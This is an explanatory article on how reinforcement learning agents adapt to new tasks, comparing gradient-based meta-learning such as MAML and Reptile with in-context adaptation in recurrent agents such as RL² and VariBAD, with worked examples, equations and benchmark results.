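# How reinforcement learning agents adapt to unseen tasks: changing their weights or inferring the task in context

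## Tasks, policies and the two ways to adapt

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This method has produced programs that master Go and controllers that let robots walk over difficult ground. In most of this work, the agent trains on the same problem it will later face. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such agents often do badly after even slight changes to their environment.

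An agent can adapt to an unseen task in two ways. With weight adaptation, it continues training, which changes its weights (the numbers in its neural network that training sets). With in-context adaptation, it keeps its weights fixed and works out from recent experience which task it faces and how to act. That recent experience is the "context", which the network either receives as input or carries in a memory from step to step. The two methods differ in speed and, more contentiously, in how far a task can be from the training tasks before they stop working.

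### A robot and a hidden spot

A robot stands in the middle of a round floor with a radius of one metre. It has to reach a spot on the edge, but it cannot see where the spot is. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) uses nearly the same example, and it is enough to define the vocabulary.

The *state* is the robot's position. An *action* is a step of ten centimetres in some direction. The *reward* is 1 on reaching the spot and 0 on every other step. One attempt is an *episode*: it starts in the middle and ends when the robot arrives or has taken 50 steps. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each discounted by how late it comes:

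$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ marks the end of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), so a direct route to it is better than a detour. The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In modern systems it is a neural network with weights $\theta$.

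A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, and rules for where an episode starts and how each action changes the state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A *task* is one such process. If someone moves the spot, the robot has a different task, with the same floor and steps but a different reward function. A *task distribution* is a set of tasks with a probability for each, such as one task for every place on the edge, all equally likely. Tasks in one distribution usually share their states and actions and differ in their rewards or dynamics. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game in which rain changes how slippery the track is.

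If the spot never moved, a policy based only on the robot's position would be enough. For example, it could always head north-east from the middle. When the spot moves between tasks, no such policy can do well in all of them, because the same position calls for different steps. Beck and colleagues formalize this by treating the task's identity as a part of the state that the agent cannot observe. The agent then has to act on its history of where it went, what it did there and what reward followed. It must retain information from that history in either its weights or its context.

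### Learning by changing the weights

Most of the agents in this field learn by some form of *policy gradient*. The agent acts, and training then nudges the weights so that actions with better-than-expected results become more probable. The basic version, REINFORCE, updates the weights after each episode as follows, in the form given by Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\bigl(G_t-b(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

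The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights so that action $a_t$ becomes more likely in state $s_t$. The bracketed term sets how far to move, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, and the baseline $b(s_t)$ estimates the return the agent could expect from that state before choosing an action. Their difference estimates the *advantage* of the action. The constant $\eta$ is the step size.

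Suppose the robot walks ten steps to the edge, follows the edge for forty more and finds nothing. It has ruled out four metres of an edge about 6.3 metres long. But every return in the episode is zero, so without a baseline the policy-gradient update is exactly zero, and with a positive baseline it only makes the moves of that episode a little less likely. In both cases, the weights don't record which stretch is empty. Policy gradients are also noisy. Beck and colleagues note that a good estimate generally takes many episodes and that a single step can make the policy worse. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that even a series of good steps may not lead to the best policy, because the gradient is only a local direction.

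*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant often used to train language models. The model attempts the same question several times, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for a second network that learns a baseline. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them.

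### Training an agent to adapt

*Fine-tuning* prepares an agent for a new task by training it on something related and then continuing the training on the new task. The original training does not take the later fine-tuning into account. *Meta-reinforcement learning* instead trains the agent on many tasks and optimizes how well it performs after it has had a chance to adapt to each one.

That gives training two levels. The *inner loop* is the adaptation within one task. It takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ that the agent has gathered there and turns it into adapted parameters for the policy, $\phi=f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. The *outer loop* is the training across tasks. It adjusts $\theta$, which now stands for everything that the tasks share, so that the inner loop works better. In slightly simplified notation, the objective that Beck and colleagues give is

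$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{f_\theta}\bigl[G(\tau_{K+1})+\dots+G(\tau_H)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

To compute this objective, we draw a task $\mathcal{M}$ from the task distribution and let the agent spend $H$ episodes $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_H$ in it while the inner loop $f_\theta$ adapts the policy. These $H$ episodes form a *trial*. We ignore the returns of the first $K$ episodes and add up the rest, then average this sum over many runs and tasks.

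The choice of $K$ affects what the agent learns to do. If the robot has three episodes and the returns from the first two don't count ($K=2$), it can search one stretch of the edge in the first episode and the rest in the second, then walk straight to the spot in the third. Ordinary training on single episodes does not reward a search that finds nothing, because the search only helps in a later episode. With $K=0$ every episode counts, so the robot has to weigh the benefit of exploring against the return it may lose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a strategy of exploring first and exploiting afterwards is itself a reinforcement learning algorithm, learned by the agent rather than written by a programmer.

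One drawback is a much longer training phase. Beck and colleagues add that an inner loop that fits the training tasks closely may work less well on other tasks.

### Where the new information ends up

The objective does not specify $f_\theta$, which can be a policy gradient step. In MAML, the best-known method of this type, the outer loop trains starting weights from which one or a few such steps are enough to adapt. After adaptation, $\phi$ is a new set of weights that holds what the agent learned about the task. That information remains until further training overwrites it, even if the episodes are no longer stored.

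$f_\theta$ can also be the ordinary running of a network with memory. In RL², the standard example, a recurrent network receives the current state and its previous action and reward at every step, and updates its *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it passes on to the next step. This hidden state is $\phi$, which carries over between episodes within a trial and is reset for each new task. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can instead use its input window, which holds the past steps themselves. Attending to a long history takes a lot of computation, so designers often keep only a fixed number of the most recent steps, and earlier steps no longer affect the agent's behaviour.

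The difference is large for the searching robot. After one unsuccessful episode, its memory can hold "nothing between north and south-east", and this can change its next step. The gradient step can only happen after the episode ends, and the arithmetic above showed that there is then almost no information to use.

In-context adaptation also depends on weight changes. The outer loop changes the weights on both routes, often with the same policy gradient. A randomly initialised recurrent network has a hidden state too, but it can't use that state to adapt to a new task until hours or months of weight updates over many tasks have trained it to do so. "Fixed weights" describes only the phase in which the trained agent meets the new task. The same holds for language agents like those Jiang and colleagues train. The outer loop adjusts the language model's weights, while the policy changes between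 attempts because the text in its context window changes.

A trained network may use its context only for *task identification*, which means recognising which of its training tasks it is in and recalling how to act there. Alternatively, its fixed weights may run an *in-context learning algorithm*, a procedure that improves behaviour even on tasks unlike those in training. The two can look exactly alike on the training tasks. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions task identification as one hypothesis for why early recurrent agents did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks.

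Some methods combine the two routes. Beck and colleagues describe agents that adapt through their memory and then also receive policy gradient updates at test time. They also describe CAVIA, a relative of MAML that leaves all the weights unchanged and applies the gradient steps to a short vector of extra inputs. It uses gradient updates, like methods that change the weights, but stores task information outside the weights, much like in-context methods. The inner loop can also work without trial and error. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) replaces the practice episodes with a written instruction for the task and computes the change to the policy's parameters from that text in a single step.

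### What "unseen" can mean

Researchers often write that they tested an agent on unseen tasks, and the word covers claims of very different strength.

It can mean a new draw from the training distribution. If training put the spot anywhere on the edge with equal chance, a spot at 73 degrees is new in the sense that the robot has probably never had to find that exact one. It has, however, practised on all the neighbours. The game benchmark Procgen works in this way: an agent trains on 200 levels that a program builds from random seeds, and the test draws on the full range of levels that the program can build. Kirk and colleagues observe that with levels of this kind an experimenter can hardly test anything stronger, having no control over what varies from seed to seed. (They call the seed or parameter that fixes a level its "context", which has nothing to do with the context of in-context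 adaptation.)

An unseen task can also be one in which a familiar parameter takes a value outside the training range. For example, the spot was always on the northern half of the edge in training and is now on the southern half, or the floor is now twice as wide. Kirk and colleagues distinguish this extrapolation from a subtler case in which each value is familiar but the combination is new. For example, training might pair small floors with dry surfaces and large floors with wet ones, while the test floor is large and dry.

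In the strongest sense, an unseen task has different objects, goals or rules from the training tasks. For example, the robot might have to push a box to the spot, or find a key before the spot gives any reward. Skill at searching an edge may help, but it is not enough to solve the task.

Variations outside the range and new tasks are both *out-of-distribution*, which means they have zero probability under the training distribution. The line between the two is not sharp, because each is formally just another Markov decision process. A spot that takes a point from the robot, for example, is either a new rule or the old reward parameter set to −1, depending on how the designer described the family of tasks. Calling a task "out-of-distribution" therefore means little unless we know the training tasks. Whether a task is out-of-distribution matters most for a network that only identifies tasks.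 A robot with such a network, trained only on spots in the northern half, might keep searching there when the spot is in the south, since every task it can recognise has its spot in the north. Gradient steps are more promising in such cases, because some of these methods are *consistent*, at least in theory, which means that with unlimited data they would reach the best solution of any task.

### Success at once and improvement with experience

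An agent can score well on an unseen task without adapting to it. If someone gives the robot the coordinates of the spot, a well-trained policy takes it straight there, even if the robot never visited that spot in training. The robot learns nothing new in doing so. This is *zero-shot* success, a good result without any prior practice on the task. It is useful, and often what an engineer wants.

The usual definition of a zero-shot test allows some adaptation. Kirk and colleagues rule out any training on the test task and any data from it beforehand, but they let a policy with memory adjust during the single episode on which they score it. A robot on an unexpectedly slippery floor could detect in its first few steps that it is sliding, then take shorter steps. Its score would still count as zero-shot, although it had adapted in context.

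Seeing whether an agent adapts requires a curve of its return over successive episodes. Hoppmann and Scholz separate the speed of adaptation, which is the slope of this curve, from sample efficiency, which concerns how much experience the agent needs to adapt. Moeini and colleagues use the term *in-context improvement* for a curve that rises as the context fills up while the weights stay fixed. An agent with a high, flat curve may be far more useful than one with a low, rising curve, but only the rising curve is evidence of adaptation.

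Repeated attempts can also raise a score by luck alone. An agent with no memory that succeeds one time in five has about a 49 percent chance ($1-0.8^3$) of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Success "within three attempts" is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned from the first two. A fairer test compares the agent's score with its score when its memory is wiped between attempts.

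## Adapting by gradient steps: MAML on simulated runners

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, is about the simplest form of weight adaptation in meta-reinforcement learning. The agent has an ordinary policy network without memory, except that the outer loop has trained its starting weights. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) tested the idea on image classification, curve fitting and simulated robots that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction.

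### One round of training

A round starts with a batch of tasks from the training distribution. In each task $i$, the policy with the starting weights $\theta$ acts for several episodes. From these trajectories the agent estimates the gradient of its expected return $J_i$, and it takes one step uphill:

$$\phi_i=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size of the inner loop. The policy with the new weights $\phi_i$ then goes back into the same task and collects fresh trajectories. Only these later returns count towards the outer objective, so the first batch of episodes is free exploration. Finally the outer loop moves the starting weights, with a step size $\beta$ of its own:

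$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i J_i(\phi_i)$$

MAML then discards the adapted weights and begins the next round from the new $\theta$. On a test task, the agent performs only the first half of the procedure, collecting episodes and taking a gradient step, and repeats this if there is time.

The outer update needs a gradient with respect to $\theta$, but the returns come from a policy with weights $\phi_i$. The chain rule connects the two:

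$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\phi_i)=\bigl(I+\alpha\nabla^2J_i(\theta)\bigr)\,\nabla J_i(\phi_i)$$

The last factor is the direction that would improve the adapted policy. The bracket comes from differentiating through the inner step, and it converts that direction into one for the starting weights $\theta$. If $\theta$ moves a little, $\phi_i$ moves by the same amount, which gives the identity matrix $I$. $\phi_i$ also shifts because the inner gradient changes with $\theta$, and the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2J_i$ measures this effect.

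### What the first-order variants leave out

Second derivatives take a lot of computation, and the simplest way to avoid them is to replace the whole bracket with $I$. The outer loop then computes the gradient at the adapted weights and applies it directly to the starting weights. Finn and colleagues tested this first-order MAML on MiniImageNet, a benchmark in which a network sorts images into five new classes after seeing one or a few labelled examples of each. With one example per class, first-order MAML reached 48.1 percent accuracy, compared with 48.7 percent for the full method, and the network computations ran about a third faster.

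Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, went further with Reptile. It trains on a sampled task for $k$ gradient steps, ends up at weights $\phi_i$, and moves the start part of the way there:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon\,(\phi_i-\theta)$$

Besides the second derivatives, Reptile drops the separate batch of data on which MAML evaluates the adapted weights. With $k=1$, the difference $\phi_i-\theta$ is $\alpha$ times the task's gradient at $\theta$, so on average Reptile does the same as joint training, which optimizes one set of weights for the average task.

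With more inner steps, the methods differ. Nichol and colleagues expanded the updates for small step sizes and found the same two terms in all three algorithms. One is the joint-training gradient. The other pushes the initial weights towards values at which gradients from different batches of the same task agree, so that a step computed on one batch also helps on the next. For two batches, the coefficient of the second term relative to the first is $2\alpha$ in MAML, $\alpha$ in first-order MAML and $\alpha/2$ in Reptile, so the two methods that need less computation keep this term but give it less influence. Nichol and colleagues had at that point obtained only negative results with Reptile in reinforcement learning.

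### A goal on a line

A toy example with a single weight shows why gradient steps can work far from the training tasks, and also when they don't. The weight $\theta$ is the agent's position on a line, the task is a goal $g$, and the return is $-(\theta-g)^2$. Training draws $g$ uniformly from $[-1,1]$. The gradient is $2(g-\theta)$, so with a step size of $\alpha=0.25$ the inner step is

$$\theta'=\theta+0.25\cdot 2(g-\theta)=\theta+\tfrac12(g-\theta)$$

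Each step covers half of the remaining distance. Averaged over the training goals, the return after one step is $-\tfrac14(\theta^2+\tfrac13)$, which is highest at $\theta=0$. The outer loop therefore converges to the middle of the range.

If the goal is at $g=3$, well outside the training range, the error starts at 3 and falls to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 after one, two and three steps. The agent keeps getting closer because the slope of the return points to the goal from anywhere on the line, whether or not training included such a goal. By contrast, an agent that infers the goal from its experience, and whose guesses stay within $[-1,1]$, always has an error of at least 2, however much it observes. This limit on its guesses is an assumption, and some memory networks may extrapolate, but training never rewarded an output of 3.

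Inside the range, the inferring agent does better. Suppose $g=0.8$. A first try at 0 yields a return of $-0.64$, which leaves only $0.8$ and $-0.8$ as candidates for $g$, and a second try shows which is correct. The gradient agent is still 0.2 away from $g$ after two steps.

The result also depends on the step size, because each step multiplies the error by $1-2\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, a single step would reach any goal exactly, and above $\alpha=1$ the agent would overshoot by more each time. Finn and colleagues fixed the step size by hand, but noted that the outer loop could learn it too.

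This example is too simple to show an advantage of meta-training over joint training, which would also settle on $\theta=0$. Nichol and colleagues show the advantage with sine waves of random height and phase. The average of all these waves is zero everywhere, so a jointly trained network learns to output zero, which does little to make it form useful features. MAML and Reptile also find initial weights that output roughly zero, but the network then has features that let a short run of gradient steps on ten points reproduce the whole wave.

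So far the return has shown how far the agent is from the goal at every position. Now let the reward be 1 within 0.1 of the goal and 0 elsewhere. At $\theta=0$ with the goal at 3, the return is flat and the gradient is exactly zero, so the agent stays where it is after any number of steps. Random exploration does not solve this. If the agent's tries scatter around $\theta$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one in 330 million earns a reward. In practice, a batch of twenty tries will return twenty zeros, and a policy gradient learns nothing from them. Even for the familiar goal at 0.8, about 40 percent of such batches contain no success. A method that is consistent in theory may therefore never collect any data it can learn from.

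### The cheetah and the ant

All the reinforcement learning tests in the 2017 MAML paper used the helpful kind of reward. In the easiest, which was close to the toy example, a point in a square had to find a goal, and its reward was the negative squared distance to that goal. The harder tests used two bodies simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, a "half-cheetah" that runs in a vertical plane and a four-legged "ant" that moves in three dimensions.

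In the velocity tasks, the reward was the negative of the absolute difference between the body's speed and a target. Targets were drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 for the cheetah and from 0 to 3 for the ant. In the direction tasks, the reward was the body's speed either forwards or backwards, depending on the task. Each episode lasted 200 time steps. Each gradient step used 20 episodes, or 40 in the ant's direction task, and the outer loop optimized the return after a single gradient step.

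Finn and colleagues compared MAML with fine-tuning a policy pretrained on all the tasks together, training from random weights, and an "oracle" that received the goal as an input and so didn't need to infer it. In an appendix, they added a variant that, like CAVIA, adapts only a short vector of extra inputs. Average returns after each step were as follows.

| Task and method | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
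|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, MAML | −40.41 | −11.68 | −3.33 | −3.23 |
| Point, input vector only | −42.42 | −13.90 | −5.17 | −3.18 |
| Half-cheetah direction, MAML | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |
| Half-cheetah direction, input vector only | −40.49 | −44.08 | −38.27 | −42.50 |

The half-cheetah gained 344 points in the first step and only 22 in the next two. The input vector did nearly as well as the full method on the point task but did not adapt at all on the half-cheetah. In the velocity tasks, MAML adapted much faster than the pretrained policy. Training from random weights did very poorly over a few steps, with returns below −200 for the cheetah and below −25 for the ant, but pretraining was sometimes worse. Pretraining can be expected to struggle on the direction tasks because the rewards for speed cancel when averaged over both directions, so a policy without access to the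 goal has nothing to gain from running either way.

These results were striking at the time, but they are evidence of something fairly narrow. There are only two direction tasks, forwards and backwards, and the agent trains on both, so neither is an unseen task at test time. The agent only needs to find out which direction is rewarded, and the gradient step provides that one bit of information. Deleu and Bengio (2018) repeated the experiment in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* and found that their half-cheetah already ran much better backwards than forwards before any adaptation. The gradient step improved its backward running little and mainly switched it to running forwards when the task required it.

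The velocity tasks do have new targets, but these come from a familiar range. Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that such a range includes some very easy tasks, since a runner with a target speed near zero can stand still. In their tests with the ant, only targets near zero gave learning curves that rose steadily, and averaging over all speeds hides this. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, called half-cheetah a weak benchmark and used a footnote to tell researchers to stop using it, because a linear policy can solve it and a few gradient steps from a random start are enough to learn it.

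### The price of a gradient step

The runner completes 20 episodes of 200 time steps each, or 4,000 time steps, before its behaviour first changes. That much data is easy to collect in a simulator, but a robot cook, an example in *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), may touch a hot stove several times before it learns not to. Meta-training needs far more data. Each outer update on the runners used 40 tasks, so the first batches of episodes alone took 160,000 time steps per update, and Finn and colleagues ran up to 500 updates.

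Those episodes give the agent a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the step may do harm. Deleu and Bengio measured returns before and after a single step for a range of target speeds. The step helped on average, even at speeds outside the training range, where returns were lower. But it made the agent clearly worse for half-cheetah targets between 0.6 and 1.1 and ant targets between 0.6 and 1.6. These speeds are inside the training range and are roughly those at which the starting policy already did best, so the step had little room to improve returns but could still lower them. MAML's objective does not prevent this, because it counts only the return after the step. Deleu and Bengio tried adding a constraint that the step must not lower returns, but in early experiments it did not reduce the problem much. The operator of a physical robot would therefore have to check every update against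 the old policy.

Training itself can also fail. Mehta and colleagues kept the settings of the point task and changed only the square the goals were drawn from. With coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5, as in the original experiment, all five training runs converged. Three converged with ±0.3, two with ±1, and one with ±2. The results for the two larger squares suggest that simply training on a broader set of tasks may not produce broader adaptation.

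Exploration is the hardest part to learn. The starting policy collects the data for the gradient step, and the step also starts from that policy's weights. *MAME* (2019) illustrates the conflict between these roles with a goal hidden somewhere on a semicircle. The best policy before the update searches the whole region, while the best policy afterwards goes straight to the goal, so a small change in weights has to turn the first into the second. *MAME* uses a separate policy for exploration and replaces the inner policy gradient with a supervised objective, which makes the updates more stable.

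There is also a problem of credit. The starting weights influence the final return in two ways: they are where the step begins, and they determine which data $\mathcal{D}$ the agent collects for it. The full outer gradient for one task therefore has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\nabla_\theta J_i(\phi_i)+J_i(\phi_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\mathcal{D})\Bigr]$$

Here $p_\theta(\mathcal{D})$ is the probability that the starting policy collects these data. The second term makes early actions more likely if the policy did well after learning from them, even when the actions earned no reward. Stadie and colleagues pointed out that the original MAML has only the first term. They added the second, called the result E-MAML, and tested it on a grid world in which the meaning of the coloured tiles changes with every task. E-MAML learned faster than MAML there but reached about the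 same final performance, and they left open whether better exploration was the cause.

According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, leaving out the second term biases the gradient estimate, but including it adds so much noise that the biased estimate is often preferable. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, argued that earlier methods needed too much training data and had poor strategies for identifying the task because they neglected this credit or handled it naively.

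### New learning or old features

If a network can adapt in one gradient step, it may have had little left to learn. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) describe two possible explanations for MAML's success. The initial weights may make large, useful changes possible throughout the network, or the network may already contain features that serve all the tasks, so that adaptation only recombines them at the output.

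In "Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?", Raghu and colleagues ran their main experiments on MiniImageNet. After normal MAML training, they froze the network's four convolutional layers at test time, so that only the last layer could adapt. This lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 46.3 percent with one example per class, and from 63.1 to 61.0 percent with five. They also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. Accuracy stayed about the same when they removed the last layer and classified each new image by its similarity to the labelled examples. In that version, no weights change at test time and the examples act as context, which is close to in-context adaptation.

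This is good evidence for feature reuse in image classification when the test tasks resemble the training tasks, but it may not carry over to tasks that differ more. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites results for BOIL, a MAML variant that adapts the earlier layers and keeps the last one fixed. BOIL beat MAML when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images, which suggests that relying on old features hurts performance when the domain changes.

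The evidence is thinner for reinforcement learning. Raghu and colleagues trained ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), in which the inner step changes only the last layer, but they did not repeat the freezing and similarity tests on runners. ANIL matched MAML on the point task (−20.1 against −20.3), did somewhat better on half-cheetah velocity (−120.9 against −139.0), and scored 363 against 170 on half-cheetah direction. That last gap probably reflects unstable training more than any merit of ANIL. Each figure averages just three runs, and they acknowledge that their MAML results do not match the original ones, where a single step gave 293.

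Changing only the last layer was enough for these runners. This is not very surprising, since a linear policy can solve half-cheetah, and it may reflect the benchmark more than MAML. Adapting all the weights instead of only the last layer would matter on a task that needs a feature the network lacks. Gradient steps on all the weights could in principle build that feature, with far more data than twenty episodes, but changes to the last layer could not.

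## Adapting by inference: recurrent agents on slot-machine problems

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour after a single reward, whereas the simulated runners had to complete 20 episodes before MAML changed theirs. Slot machines are useful for studying such agents because mathematicians have worked out the optimal strategy for simple ones, and researchers can compare a trained network's behaviour with it.

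In a *bandit problem*, a machine has several arms, and each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The player does not know these win rates and has a limited number of pulls. Pulling an arm does not change the machine, so the only difficulty is learning from the results while still collecting wins. Each machine, with its own win rates, is one task.

### A learning algorithm inside a memory

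Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, introduced the standard recurrent method in the same month. In the version of Duan and colleagues, the hidden state $\phi$ changes at every step according to

$$\phi_t=f_\theta(\phi_{t-1},\,s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1},\,d_{t-1})$$

and the network chooses its next action from $\phi_t$. The flag $d$ is 1 if an episode has just ended. The previous action and reward are the network's only record of what it tried and how that went. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward, their agent played at chance level even on the easiest machines.

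Like the hidden state, the training objective spans the whole trial. The outer loop is an ordinary policy gradient on the trial's total reward, with no exploration episodes excluded from that total ($K=0$). A pull that loses but reveals the better arm therefore gets credit for the wins that follow.

To test this, Duan and colleagues drew each arm's win rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared the trained network with three methods designed by hand. Thompson sampling randomly guesses each arm's win rate, favoring rates that fit the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest guess. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its win rate. The Gittins index scores each arm on its record and pulls the one with the highest score. No method does better than the Gittins index when the arms are independent and the game is endless, with later rewards counting for less. The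 table shows average total rewards over 1,000 machines.

| Setting | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can slightly outperform Gittins in short games because those games are finite and the experiment used approximate indices. In the longest game, RL² fell clearly behind. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate Gittins play, and it matched Gittins. So the network could hold a good enough algorithm in its memory, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

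A learned algorithm can also do things that the standard ones don't. Wang and colleagues built a game of five pulls on eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the rest paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. An agent that pulls the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average from that pull and 5 from each of the other four, for a total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one until one pays 5 earns 11 on average. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm first. Thompson sampling never does so, even with the correct prior, because the eleventh arm isn't the best one in any version of the game.

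In another of their experiments, two pictures appeared on a screen, and choosing the same one earned a reward throughout an episode. The test pictures had never appeared in training, but the rule that exactly one of the two earned a reward was unchanged. From the second attempt on, a successfully trained agent always chose the right picture, whatever it had chosen first.

### Why total reward favours Bayesian play

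The network is given only the history of what has happened so far, with no label for the task it is in. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that this is enough to push it towards Bayesian reasoning.

Suppose training uses only two machines, equally often. The first has win rates of 0.9 on arm 1 and 0.1 on arm 2, and the second has these rates reversed. Take 1,000 training games that all open with arm 1. About 450 of the 500 games on the first machine open with a win, and about 50 of the 500 on the second do. Of the 500 games that open with a win, 90 percent are therefore on the first machine, which is what Bayes' rule gives. In these games, a second pull of arm 1 wins 82 percent of the time ($0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$), and a pull of arm 2 wins only 18 percent of the time. The policy gradient makes arm 1 more likely after a win because that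 earned more. The games that share a history already come in the right proportions, so this happens without any part of the program calculating the probability that the machine is the first one.

The same holds for any history $h$ of actions and results. If $Q(h,a)$ is the best expected total reward from there on after action $a$, then

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}_{M}\bigl[\,r+\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\,\bigr]$$

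The sum runs over the training tasks $M$, each weighted by its probability given the history, and $h'$ is the history with the new action and reward added. A policy that always picks the action with the highest $Q$ is *Bayes-optimal*, which means no other policy earns a higher expected return given the evidence so far and the prior $P(M)$, which is the training distribution. The agent needs no separate exploration bonus because $Q(h',a')$ already includes the value of what it will have learned. It explores only as much as exploring raises its expected return.

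The argument concerns the best solution to the training problem, which training may not find. The network also needs enough memory, but it doesn't have to store the whole history. For a machine with independent arms, the number of wins and losses on each arm is enough, because their order doesn't affect the best next pull.

### How close trained networks come

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using fourteen tasks with known exact solutions. In ten, a recurrent network had to predict the next observation, such as a coin toss with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits with 20 pulls per game, and the researchers computed Gittins indices for these.

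They first compared behaviour. On the prediction tasks, they measured the distance between the network's probabilities and the exact ones at every step. On the bandits, they compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. After training, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents, and in the illustrations they remained so for 30 steps. Ten training runs from different random weights behaved differently at first but ended near the same Bayes-optimal behaviour. On the bandits, this took 100 million training steps.

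Two agents can behave the same way but compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues trained a small extra network to translate the recurrent network's memory into the exact agent's win and loss statistics. They then checked whether the exact agent produced the same outputs from the translated state, and it nearly always did. Translation in the other direction worked less well. The researchers suspect this is because the recurrent network stores more information than necessary. For example, the tosses heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the exact agent in the same state but may leave the recurrent network in two different ones.

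The match between memory states is weak evidence by itself. On the bandits, even untrained networks scored well on it, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state, from which a second network can recover the counts. The agreement in outputs is stronger evidence, because only the trained networks showed it. The experiment strongly supports the claim that training can produce Bayes-optimal players on familiar tasks. But the problems were small and the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so it doesn't show how the networks would do on unfamiliar ones.

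### Separating the belief from the policy

In RL², the network's memory mixes what it has inferred about the task with everything else it stores. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) splits the agent into one part that forms a belief about the task and another that chooses actions based on that belief.

The first part, the *encoder*, is a recurrent network that reads the history and estimates a few numbers $m$, which are a learned description of the task. For each number, it outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. A wide curve means the agent is still unsure of that number. The policy receives the current state along with these means and standard deviations, so it can take the uncertainty into account when it acts.

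A third network, the *decoder*, exists only to train the encoder. Given $m$, it has to predict the rewards and next states of the entire trial, including the part after the encoder stopped reading. At step $t$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m\mid h_t)}\bigl[\log p(\tau\mid m)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(m\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m\mid h_{t-1})\bigr)$$

Here $q(m\mid h_t)$ is the encoder's belief and $\tau$ stands for all the states and rewards of the trial, given the actions. The first term is high when the belief supports good predictions. The second penalizes changes in the belief since the previous step, so each step's belief serves as the prior for the next. Because the decoder must also predict the future, the encoder must infer information about places the agent has not yet visited.

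In their experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the encoder, which produces the belief, only on prediction and the policy only on reward. At test time they discarded the decoder and took no gradient steps. Without the decoder and its objective during training, the method would reduce to RL².

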